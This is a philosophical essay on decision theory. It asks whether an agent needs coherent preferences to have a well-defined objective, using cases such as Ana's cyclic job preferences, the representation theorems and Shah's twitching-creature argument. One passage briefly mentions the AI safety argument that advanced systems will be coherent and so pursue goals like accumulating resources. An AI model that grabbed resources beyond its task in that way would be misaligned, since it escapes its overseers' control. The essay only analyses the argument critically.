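# Must an agent have coherent preferences before it can have a well-defined objective?

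## What do "coherent" and "well-defined objective" mean?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they want some things more than others and are unsure what their actions will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account, an agent should take the option that is best on average by its own measure of what is good. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences are coherent, meaning that they fit together in certain ways, behaves as if it were maximising a single numerical quantity.

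By this result, coherent preferences give an agent something to maximise. People often infer the converse, that an agent whose preferences form a cycle or leave some options unranked has nothing definite to maximise, and so no well-defined objective. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "coherent" means, and even more on what "well-defined" means.

### Preferences, gaps and cycles

An agent's *preference relation* records which options the agent ranks at least as high as which others. Suppose a diner is comparing soup and salad. If the diner ranks soup at least as high as salad but not the reverse, the diner *strictly prefers* soup. If the diner ranks each at least as high as the other, the diner is *indifferent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference this way. If the diner ranks neither dish at least as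 high as the other, the diner has what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference because the diner does not hold the dishes equal.

There is some dispute about what preferences are. Most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. A rival view, proposed by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, defines preferences by the choices an agent makes. On that view, preferences seem to have no gaps, because a diner who has to order always orders something.

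*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. This is easy to accept for investment portfolios, but harder when the options are teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. Many choices also don't require completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone who likes one of five objects best can choose among the five without ranking the other four.

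*Transitivity* requires that if soup ranks at least as high as salad, and salad at least as high as bread, then soup ranks at least as high as bread. *Acyclicity* is weaker and rules out only cycles, which are chains of strict preference that return to their start. The standard example of the difference is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. These preferences violate transitivity, which would require the thousandth cup to rank as high as the first. They contain no cycle, because the drinker strictly prefers one cup to another only when it has less sugar.

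Gustafsson describes another coffee drinker, whose preferences do form a cycle. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those comparisons she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

### Ana and Ben

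Suppose Ana is choosing among three job contracts, taken from a story that Gustafsson sets in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. Ana prefers A to B and B to C, because the difference in pay is small in each case and she would rather have the more prestigious post. But she prefers C to A, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh prestige. Her preferences over the three contracts are complete, since she has ranked every pair, but they are cyclic and therefore not transitive.

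Ben has no preference between a career as a lawyer (A) and a career as a clarinettist (B), a pair that the philosopher Joseph Raz used in 1986. He prefers the legal career with an extra 10 euros (A+) to A, because he likes money, but he still has no preference between A+ and B.

If Ben's preferences are transitive, he has a gap between the two careers and is not indifferent between them. If he were indifferent, he would prefer anything better than A to B, so adding 10 euros to A would make him prefer it to B, which it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of this argument in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and an explicit version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce. The philosopher Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument.

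The same test answers the point about the diner who has to order something. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, compares two choices. The first is between two pots of ten dollar bills each, and adding a dollar to either pot decides it. The second is between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either option may not decide it. A person who has to choose will pick something in both cases, so the pick doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap, but the person's response to the extra dollar does.

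Ben's preferences are transitive and contain no cycle. He fails only completeness, as Ana fails only transitivity.

### From rankings to numbers

A *utility function* assigns numbers to options or outcomes in a way that matches the agent's preferences. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the function could assign the three cities 3, 2 and 1 respectively. It could also assign them 100, 2 and 1, because so far only the order matters.

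The distances between the numbers matter once the options include lotteries. A *lottery* yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and its *expected value* is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by those probabilities. An even chance of $50 or $150 has an expected value of ½ × $50 + ½ × $150, which is $100. Most people would rather have $100 for certain, and Lara Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that this preference does not seem irrational. This is one reason decision theorists average utilities instead of dollars. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery has an expected utility of ¾, so Bangkok must also have a utility of ¾.

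*Coherence* in the full sense applies to preferences over lotteries and requires completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), independence means that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it keeps that preference when an equal share of some third lottery is mixed into each. Continuity means that preferences don't reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly. Ana and Ben are both incoherent even before lotteries are considered.

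Ngo (2019) stresses in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that coherence also concerns preferences at a single moment. Someone who wants tea at breakfast and coffee at noon violates none of the conditions, whereas Ana holds all three of her preferences at once.

### Four senses of "well-defined objective"

Asking whether Ana and Ben have well-defined objectives might mean asking whether their objectives are *representable*, that is, whether some utility function matches their preferences. For Ana, such a function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) can't be greater than itself. No function exactly matches Ben's preferences either. Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, but Ben neither prefers one of the two careers nor considers them equally good. Many functions still respect all of Ben's strict preferences,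 which no function can do for Ana. For example, a function can assign 1 to A, 2 to A+, and 0, 1.5 or 40 to B.

Someone making a decision may care less about numbers than about whether the preferences can guide a choice. An objective is *optimisable* if every set of options contains a *maximal option*, meaning one to which no available alternative is strictly preferred. Gustafsson states the usual rule of choice as permission to take an option if and only if it is maximal. Offered only A and B, Ana takes A, but when all three contracts are available she prefers some other contract to each one, so she cannot follow the rule. Ben can follow it when offered A, A+ and B. He rejects A because A+ is better, and his preferences permit either A+ or B but don't settle which to take.

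Philosophers of mind tend to ask a further question, whether there is a fact of the matter about what the agent is aiming at. If there is, the objective is *determinate*. It seems clear that Ana wants prestige and money, but much less clear how she weighs one against the other. Reversing any one of her three preferences would turn the cycle into a consistent ranking, with a different contract on top each time, and nothing in the cycle favours one reversal over another.

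It is hard to say what sort of gap Ben has in his preferences. Perhaps he has not thought hard enough, and there is a ranking for him to discover. Perhaps he has thought about it and concluded that neither career ranks above the other and they are not equal. Or it may be indeterminate which of the ordinary attitudes he has, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The difference matters because, as Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, the standard argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences, but works if their preferences must be complete and may only be indeterminate.

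An objective is *recoverable* if an observer could identify it from the agent's behaviour. A determinate objective may not be recoverable, because the agent may hide it or never face a choice that would reveal it. A coherent agent's objective should in principle be recoverable. Buchak explains that pairwise preferences over lotteries are enough to fix an agent's utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, even if the agent could not find it by introspection.

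Ana's choices are harder to interpret. An observer who sees her take A over B, then B over C, then C over A cannot tell from these choices alone whether she has stable cyclic preferences, changed her mind, or made one slip. Ben's choices may be even harder to interpret. Suppose he picks arbitrarily whenever he has no preference, and takes A over B on Monday, B over A+ on Tuesday, and A+ over A on Wednesday. An observer who treats every choice as a strict preference will wrongly conclude that his preferences are cyclic, like Ana's.

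Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning score its actions with a numerical reward function, so in one sense they have written down an objective. But *Math for AI safety* treats predicting a trained agent's effective utility function from its training as work still to be done.

### Three forms of the precondition claim

The claim that an agent needs coherent preferences before it can have an objective has versions that differ greatly in strength. In the strongest version, an incoherent agent has no aim at all. Donald Davidson came close to this in 1976 when he compared preference to length. He asked what it would mean to measure length with a number if length were not transitive. We have to interpret "longer than" as transitive, and Davidson held that the same is true of "preferred to". If so, Ana's cycle is a reason to doubt that "prefers" is the right word for what she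 does.

Buchak describes a similar but more lenient view. An interpreter looks for the coherent set of preferences closest to the agent's actual ones and infers the agent's beliefs and desires from that set, so occasional lapses matter little. For example, a woman who gets up at seven to run most mornings but sometimes sleeps through the alarm still counts as preferring to exercise in the morning. The interpreter treats the agent as unintelligible, that is, as not acting intentionally, only if no coherent set is close.

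Other writers accept that an incoherent agent can have aims but object that she defeats them. In what is known as a money pump, a trader could charge Ana a small fee for each swap until she has her original contract back and less money. Ben's gap may expose him to a similar but less certain loss. The loss counts against Ana only by her own preferences, so anyone who makes this objection has already granted that she has some. According to Thornley, people working on AI safety have discussed arguments of this kind for about fifteen years, usually to support the prediction that sufficiently advanced systems will be coherent.

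Someone could also grant that an agent has aims, and even that she pursues them without loss, but hold that nobody else can identify or serve them. Buchak raises a similar worry about people in general. If psychologists found that a person has no beliefs and desires that stay the same when her choices are presented differently, that would undermine attempts to infer her beliefs and desires from her preferences. The worry becomes practical when somebody has to act on another's behalf. If a friend with authority to sign for Ana signs one of the three contracts while all are still open, Ana will prefer another to the one signed. Ben's friend can accept either career for him without going against Ben's preferences, but cannot tell from those preferences which one to accept.

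## What do the representation theorems prove?

A representation theorem proves that preferences of a certain kind can be described as maximising some function, and establishes how far that function is unique. The simplest such theorem can be proved in a few lines. These theorems are the main reason for thinking that a coherent agent has something definite to maximise.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

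If a diner has complete and transitive preferences over a finite menu, we can score each dish by counting the dishes she likes no better than it, including the dish itself. If the menu is soup, salad and bread, and she prefers soup to salad and salad to bread, then soup scores 3, salad 2 and bread 1.

Such scores always match the preferences. If dish x ranks at least as high as dish y, then by transitivity x also ranks at least as high as everything that y does, so x's score can't be lower than y's. If x does not rank at least as high as y, then by completeness y ranks at least as high as x. Y's score then includes every dish that x's score includes, plus y itself, which x's score does not include. So y, the preferred dish, scores higher.

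Conversely, preferences that exactly match a utility function must be complete and transitive, because of any two numbers, one is at least as high as the other, and "at least as high as" is transitive among numbers. When there are finitely many options and none involve lotteries, those two conditions are all that a representable objective requires.

Ana prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each contract's score is the number of contracts it ranks at least as high as, including itself, all three score 2. Equal scores would mean that Ana is indifferent among the contracts, but she has a strict preference between every pair. No other scoring method would represent her preferences either, because no utility function can represent a cycle.

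Scoring also misrepresents Ben's preferences, but less seriously. The legal career with an extra 10 euros scores 2, and the two original careers score 1 each, so he appears to prefer the improved legal career to the clarinet. He doesn't, but he could come to prefer it without giving up any preference he already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in asking only that preferences be *coherently extendible* in this way, and some theorems represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. Ana can't extend her preferences into a coherent ranking, because she has already ranked every pair.

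With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that real numbers can represent a ranking. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, imagines someone entering heaven who can choose a whole number for how good each of infinitely many days will be. It seems plausible that one sequence is better than another if its number is higher on all but finitely many days. No assignment of real numbers can respect that ranking, even if the newcomer also ranks all the remaining pairs.

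Suppose a utility function gave every sequence a number, with better sequences getting higher numbers. There is no best sequence, so there would be no highest number. Any set of real numbers with no highest member contains a countable list that includes, for each number in the set, a higher one. But given any countable list of sequences, one can construct a sequence that beats them all, by making its *n*th day better than each of the first *n* days of the first *n* sequences. Its number would have to be higher than every number on the list, which is a contradiction. So the newcomer may know exactly what she wants even though no utility function matches it.

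### Measuring how much

The diner's scores carry no information beyond the order of the dishes, so they can't help her decide whether to risk bread for a chance of soup. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with such risks by considering preferences over lotteries. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity:

- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
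- *Independence.* For any lottery N and any probability *p* above zero, the agent ranks L at least as high as M if and only if she ranks a *p* chance of L (otherwise N) at least as high as a *p* chance of M (otherwise N).

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.

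Suppose Dora, a colleague of Ana's, is considering the same three contracts. Like Ana, she prefers A to B and B to C, but she also prefers A to C, and her preferences over lotteries are coherent. We can build her utility scale by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offering her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and takes B when *p* is close to 0. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of *p* in between. If that value is 0.7, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) must also be 0.7.

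Independence extends this number to other choices. Say Dora has to choose between an even chance of B or C and a 0.4 chance of A (otherwise C). She is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A, so by independence she can substitute one for the other. The even chance of B becomes a 0.35 chance of A. Now both lotteries offer only A or C, and Dora prefers the one with the 0.4 chance of A. Comparing expected utilities gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 0.7 is 0.35. The general proof does this for every lottery, replacing each outcome with an equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then comparing the chances of getting the best.

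The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of Dora's scale was arbitrary. Multiplying all her utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 12 and 5, which represent the same preferences. So we can't say that A is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as good as B for Dora, because on the new scale the ratio is 15/12, or 1.25. But ratios of differences stay the same. On either scale, the step from B up to A is 3/7 of the step from C up to B, and this ratio reflects the odds at which Dora would gamble B for A. Squaring her utilities would keep the order but change that ratio. B would get 0.49, and Dora would appear to be indifferent between B and a 0.49 chance of A, when the chance she actually considers equal to B is 0.7.

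Her utility scale is therefore like Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the unit are conventions, so nobody can compare her numbers with somebody else's. If another candidate's scale also runs from 0 to 1, that is no reason to think the two want contract A equally badly.

An agent can violate continuity and still have a clear aim. A hospital manager, for example, might always prefer fewer expected deaths and consider cost only to break ties. Her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. They violate continuity because she would not accept even a tiny added chance of a death for any saving. No function's expected value ranks lotteries as she does, so she has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, though most people would say her objective is unusually definite.

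### When nobody states the probabilities

Lotteries come with stated probabilities, but a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella has only her own estimate of the chance of rain. Frank Ramsey sketched a way to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences in his essay "Truth and Probability". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* notes that Savage later acknowledged the essay's importance.

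In Savage's 1954 theorem, an *act* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences over acts. If Dora would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires her to bet the same way whatever the prize, so that her bets depend on her beliefs about the weather and not on her taste in prizes. Another axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, corresponds to the independence axiom for lotteries. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever it rains, Dora's preference between them can't depend on what those outcomes are.

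Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy axioms like these, there are a probability function and a utility function such that the preferences maximise expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. The result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it needs stronger assumptions. Every function from states to outcomes counts as an act, and the agent must have preferences over all of them, including many that nobody could perform. Savage also assumed that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs, so an ice cream is worth as much in a blizzard as in a heatwave.

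Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes, relying on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's preferences rank propositions by how much she would welcome each as news. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

Preferences determine an agent's probabilities and utilities less fully in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Suppose a gardener thinks rain, cloud and sun equally likely and assigns them utilities of 1, 0 and –1. A second gardener gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities of 2/3, 0 and –2. Both gardeners rank every piece of news about the weather in the same order. For example, each would be as pleased to hear "rain or sun" as to hear "cloud", since both are worth 0. But the first thinks rain and sun equally likely, while the second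 thinks rain three times as likely as sun. They also disagree about ratios of utility differences, since the step from cloud to rain is as large as the step from sun to cloud for the first gardener but only a third as large for the second.

The same kind of rescaling is possible in the infinite domains that Bolker's theorem requires. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that in such domains preferences do not determine a single probability function, and that two probability functions are identical if they order all propositions the same way. So any two different probability functions that fit an agent's preferences must order at least two propositions differently by likelihood.

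Even perfectly coherent preferences may not be enough to determine how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another. Whether they are depends on which theorem applies, and therefore on what kind of thing the agent has preferences about.

### Is a utility function an aim?

Dora's preferences match the maximisation of u, but it doesn't immediately follow that she is trying to maximise u, or that the numbers correspond to anything in her mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed neither. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation it is legitimate to calculate.

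Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of the theory. The *mentalistic* reading, which philosophers usually favour, treats utilities and credences (degrees of belief) as psychologically real. The *behaviouristic* reading, which economists usually favour, treats them as merely representing the agent's preferences. Okasha argues that mentalism is better for describing how people decide, but that a theory of how they ought to decide needs behaviourism.

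One attraction of behaviourism for giving advice is that "maximise expected utility" then means only "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", and one can judge the axioms one at a time. A mentalist who gives the same advice has to explain why an agent should weight her desires by probabilities and add them up rather than, for example, give extra weight to the worst case.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that preferences should be read behaviourally even by people who want ordinary explanations of choice, in terms of what agents want and believe. Many philosophers think a behaviouristic theory can't give such explanations. Thoma replies that if the preferences in a decision-theoretic model are mental states, the model makes controversial claims about the mental causes of choice. Those claims don't fit much unreflective decision-making,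 or many choices that people make intentionally and for good reasons. Thoma instead treats preferences as a pattern in choices, from which one infers the agent's more basic desires.

On either reading, the theorems do not prove that objectives require coherence. On the behaviouristic reading, Ana has no utility function that exactly matches her preferences, but this only redescribes her cycle. Whether she wants prestige and money is a separate question, which on Thoma's view one would answer by interpreting her choices. On the mentalistic reading, Ana's desires exist independently of any theorem. A theorem can show that her desires do not combine into preferences that maximise a single quantity, but not that she has no desires.

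### Different minds with the same preferences

Savage's uniqueness result shows only that a single probability function fits the preferences of a coherent agent like Dora if she maximises expected utility. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) showed that if she might be doing something else, other descriptions fit her preferences equally well. A mentalist therefore can't rely on the theorem alone to identify her utilities and credences, even though she is coherent.

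Suppose Dora thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. For her, carrying an umbrella has utility 6 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Carrying it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she leaves it at home.

Zynda's alternative is to multiply each of Dora's probabilities by 9 and add 1. Her credence becomes 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in dry weather. These are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11 while her credence in a certainty is 10. Zynda values an act by multiplying the utility in each state by the credence in that state, subtracting the utility, and adding up the results. Carrying the umbrella gets (3.7 × 6 – 6) + (7.3 × 4 – 4) = 41.4, and leaving it gets 63. These values, like those of every other act, are nine times what they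 were before, so the old and new descriptions imply the same preferences.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses several such alternatives, including one that also changes her utilities. Suppose Dora actually thinks the chance of rain is 0.6, but outcomes in the rain matter half as much to her as in the original description, and outcomes in dry weather matter 1.75 times as much. Her preferences over acts are again the same.

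| | Expected utility | Zynda's alternative | Utilities that depend on the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain / dry | 0.3 / 0.7 | 3.7 / 7.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Utility of carrying, in rain / dry | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 7 |
| Utility of leaving, in rain / dry | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 17.5 |
| Value of carrying | 4.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 |
| Value of leaving | 7 | 63 | 7 |

A behaviourist will say that all three columns describe the same preferences and that there is nothing else to describe. To a mentalist, it matters whether they describe the same mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares credence with length. When objects are laid end to end, their lengths in metres add. But we could instead record a length of *m* metres as 10 to the power *m*. Objects of 2 and 3 metres would then be recorded as 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get 100,000, the record for 5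 metres. Physical laws would look different in this notation, but the lengths would be the same.

Zynda's alternative is a change of notation of this kind. A single rule converts each of Dora's original credences into a new one, her utilities stay the same, and the formula for valuing acts changes to compensate. The weather-dependent description changes more than notation, because no single rule converts the old utilities into the new ones. Two outcomes that were equally good for Dora can have different utilities if one occurs in the rain and the other in dry weather. So this is a different account of what she cares about, and her preferences over acts can't show whether it is true.

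The argument seems right to me only in a limited sense when applied to objectives. It counts against the idea that coherent preferences are enough to reveal an aim, but leaves open whether coherence is necessary.

### From representation to reality

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can't be used to explain what credences and utilities are, or to justify the rule that one should maximise expected utility. Many philosophers have used them for these purposes.

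Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now places a high value on putting Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers and carries out a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are still coherent and haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match the credences and utilities he actually has.

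One could object that this is impossible, because someone who reliably protects Adler can't want to endanger her. Interpretivists, who hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation of the agent assigns, have reason to make this objection. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute an interpretivist argument for physicalism about beliefs and desires. That argument relies on the claim that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what any agent believes and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply to the objection that it adds an assumption about how preferences relate to beliefs and desires. The theorem doesn't supply that assumption, so the assumption needs other support.

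If the assumption is a claim about actual people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can assign utilities that fit these choices, for example by supposing that people take special pleasure in a large percentage discount. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, it no longer has much to do with what a person wants.

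Meacham and Weisberg object to defending expected utility theory as an approximation, because other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as prospect theory, predict people's choices better. They add that a rough description would not provide the precise definition of utility that philosophers wanted from the theorems.

Prospect theory and rank-dependent utility theory assign values to outcomes, as expected utility theory does, but combine those values with probabilities differently. Some of these rival theories have their own representation theorems. So someone who violates independence may still have preferences that match a function assigning values to outcomes, even though she doesn't maximise its expected value. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) likewise presents a theorem that assigns probabilities to partly irrational agents.

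A more cautious claim is that the theorem would correctly describe people's utilities if their preferences were coherent. No psychological evidence contradicts this, but only because nobody has studied people with coherent preferences. Someone could come to have coherent preferences in many ways, and in some of them she would not be maximising expected utility.

The remaining option is to define "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. That is permissible, but people with incoherent preferences then have no utilities in this sense, though they may still have desires. I think this is the part of Meacham and Weisberg's argument that matters most for the question of objectives. Someone who infers "Ana has no objective" from "Ana has no utility function" is relying on a definition that gives no reason to accept the conclusion.

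### Do the theorems justify maximising?

The usual argument is that rational people maximise expected utility because their preferences satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who has a glass of single malt whisky in front of him. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser with puritanical tastes, he violates none of the axioms, so he can be represented as maximising expected utility even though he doesn't.

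David Christensen tried to close this gap by adding a norm. Someone who thinks B more likely than A should prefer getting a desirable prize if B is true to getting the same prize if A is true. Christensen argued that if Dora's preferences satisfy the axioms and she also follows this norm, her credences have to be probabilities.

Meacham and Weisberg found a counterexample, which replaces each of Dora's probabilities *p* below 1 with 1/(1 – *p*) – 2 and each probability of 1 with infinity. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.8 becomes 3. The new numbers put events in the same order, so Dora would stake her prizes the same way and follow Christensen's norm. But the new numbers are not probabilities, since some are negative and others are greater than 1.

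Zynda responded to this kind of problem by denying that the two sets of numbers really differ. He held that the only real features of Dora's credences are those that every suitable representation shares, and he took this to be their order. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then make no sense to say that Dora thinks rain *much* more likely than snow. Such differences in degree seem to explain how quickly people choose. People would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 over George W. Bush being an alien, but would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

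The comparison with length suggests a way to avoid that consequence. It still makes sense to say that one rope is much longer than another when lengths are recorded as powers of 10. Similarly, a mentalist can accept that some of the alternative numbers are only a different notation for Dora's credences, and still hold that she thinks rain much more likely than snow. But this doesn't rescue Christensen's argument. His norm concerns only the order of Dora's credences, so we can't use it to distinguish a change of notation from a real distortion in how confident she is.

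A defender of the argument could also draw the weaker conclusion that people should behave *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds nothing to the claim that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms, which the argument already assumed.

Another traditional justification appeals to the long run. By the laws of large numbers, someone who repeatedly takes the option with the highest expected utility will very probably do better over a long series of independent choices. Easwaran objects that a series can be good overall and still contain bad individual choices. Every actual series is also finite, so a run of bad luck is always possible. Anyone making the argument must then explain why they prefer a high probability of doing well to, say, a guarantee of avoiding the worst outcome, which is much like the question the argument was supposed to answer.

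### Starting from utilities

Easwaran proposes to build decision theory in the opposite direction, starting with an agent's credences and her ranking of outcomes and deriving from them the preferences she ought to have.

Easwaran begins with *dominance*, the very weak principle that an agent ought to prefer one act to another if it has a better outcome in every state. Dominance leaves most pairs of acts unranked. Easwaran then adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer act A to act B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. Each new rule of indifference therefore extends dominance to more pairs of acts.

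Suppose a fair coin determines the outcome of two bets. The first yields a utility of 3 on heads and 1 on tails, and the second yields 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Neither dominates the other. But heads and tails are equally likely, so it shouldn't matter if we swap the second bet's utilities, so that it yields 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The first bet dominates this swapped version, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. So the agent ought to prefer the first bet to the second.

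A further rule of Easwaran's requires indifference between two options when one's advantage in one state is matched by an equal disadvantage in an equally likely state. Suppose a bet on a fair coin yields 10 on heads and 2 on tails. Again, neither the bet nor a guaranteed 5 dominates the other. Compared with a guaranteed 6, however, the bet is better by 4 on heads and worse by 4 on tails, so the rule requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Since a guaranteed 6 dominates a guaranteed 5, she ought to prefer the bet to the guaranteed 5. The bet does have the higher expected utility, at 6, but the argument didn't assume that she should maximise expected utility.

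Easwaran proves that, given numerical probabilities and utilities, dominance and these rules together yield all the preferences of expected utility theory among acts with finite expected utility. The same principles also rank some acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, which the usual representation theorems exclude. At each stage he checks that the required preferences and indifferences do not form a cycle. He therefore derives the consistency of the preferences, which Savage had to assume.

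The resulting ranking need not be complete. Someone might find life in the army better in some ways and life in the priesthood better in others, with no overall comparison between them. And because the theory concerns the preferences that agents *ought* to have, it doesn't require anyone to have preferences over the huge range of acts that Savage considered. A person can have utilities without forming the preferences they support. If Easwaran is right, an agent can have an objective before it has coherent preferences, or without ever having them.

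This helps some incoherent agents more than others. It helps a gambler who knows how much she values each prize but violates independence when she bets. It may help Ben, because dominance needs only a partial ranking of outcomes, but Easwaran's consistency proof for trade-offs assumes that the agent can rank all of them. It doesn't help Ana, because her preferences cycle among the contracts themselves, which are outcomes, not gambles, and Easwaran assumes that strict preferences among outcomes are transitive.

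## Is the coherence requirement empty, since any behaviour maximises something?

Ana's preferences form a cycle only if contract A is the same option whether she compares it with B or with C. If we count "A after turning down B" and "A after turning down C" as different outcomes, her choices fit a ranking with no cycle: A after turning down B, then B, then C, and finally A after turning down C. If we may always split outcomes like this, nobody's preferences ever have to count as cyclic. Every agent would then meet the coherence requirement, so it could hardly distinguish agents that have objectives from agents that lack them.

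### The twitching creature

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took this idea to its limit by letting utility depend on an agent's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Even a creature that lies on the ground and twitches at irregular moments then maximises a utility function. At each moment, the function assigns 1 to the action the creature actually takes after that history and 0 to any other action. Over ten moments, its actual behaviour scores 10 and any other behaviour scores at most 9. The same method works for any behaviour, and it gives Ben a strict preference for whichever career he picks.

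The recipe needs one change to cover creatures that can cut their own lives short. Suppose the creature twitches itself off a ledge at the second moment, so it scores only 2. By keeping still at that moment, it would have lost one point but could have earned eight more afterwards. We can fix this by giving no more points after the first departure from its actual behaviour. Keeping still then scores 1, so going over the ledge is the best it can do.

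An observer could credit the creature with other utility functions too. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) suggests that the creature might want the whole universe to unfold exactly as it does, including its own twitches. Or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, so that no action is worse than any other.

Forbidding preferences over histories would rule out preferences that ordinary people have. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, much as Ana would after trading her way round the three contracts. Grace points out that the traveller has no reason to feel exploited by the airline, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

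Shah was answering the argument that highly intelligent AI systems will be coherent and will therefore pursue goals in the ordinary sense, for instance by accumulating resources. The twitching creature maximises expected utility without pursuing goals in that sense, so coherence alone doesn't imply goal pursuit. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound, but says Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

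### Maurice and Herb

Less drastic redescriptions often seem right. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Maurice, a traveller invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. He sees choosing Rome over mountaineering as cultured rather than cowardly.

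Maurice sounds quite reasonable, and his cycle disappears once we treat staying at home as two options, depending on which trip he turned down. He then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

Filipović's investor Herb, who wants only a higher return on his money, sounds much less reasonable. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Splitting "Fiat" as we split "home" removes Herb's cycle too, and it would do so whatever his reasons were, or even if he had none.

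### Changes of mind

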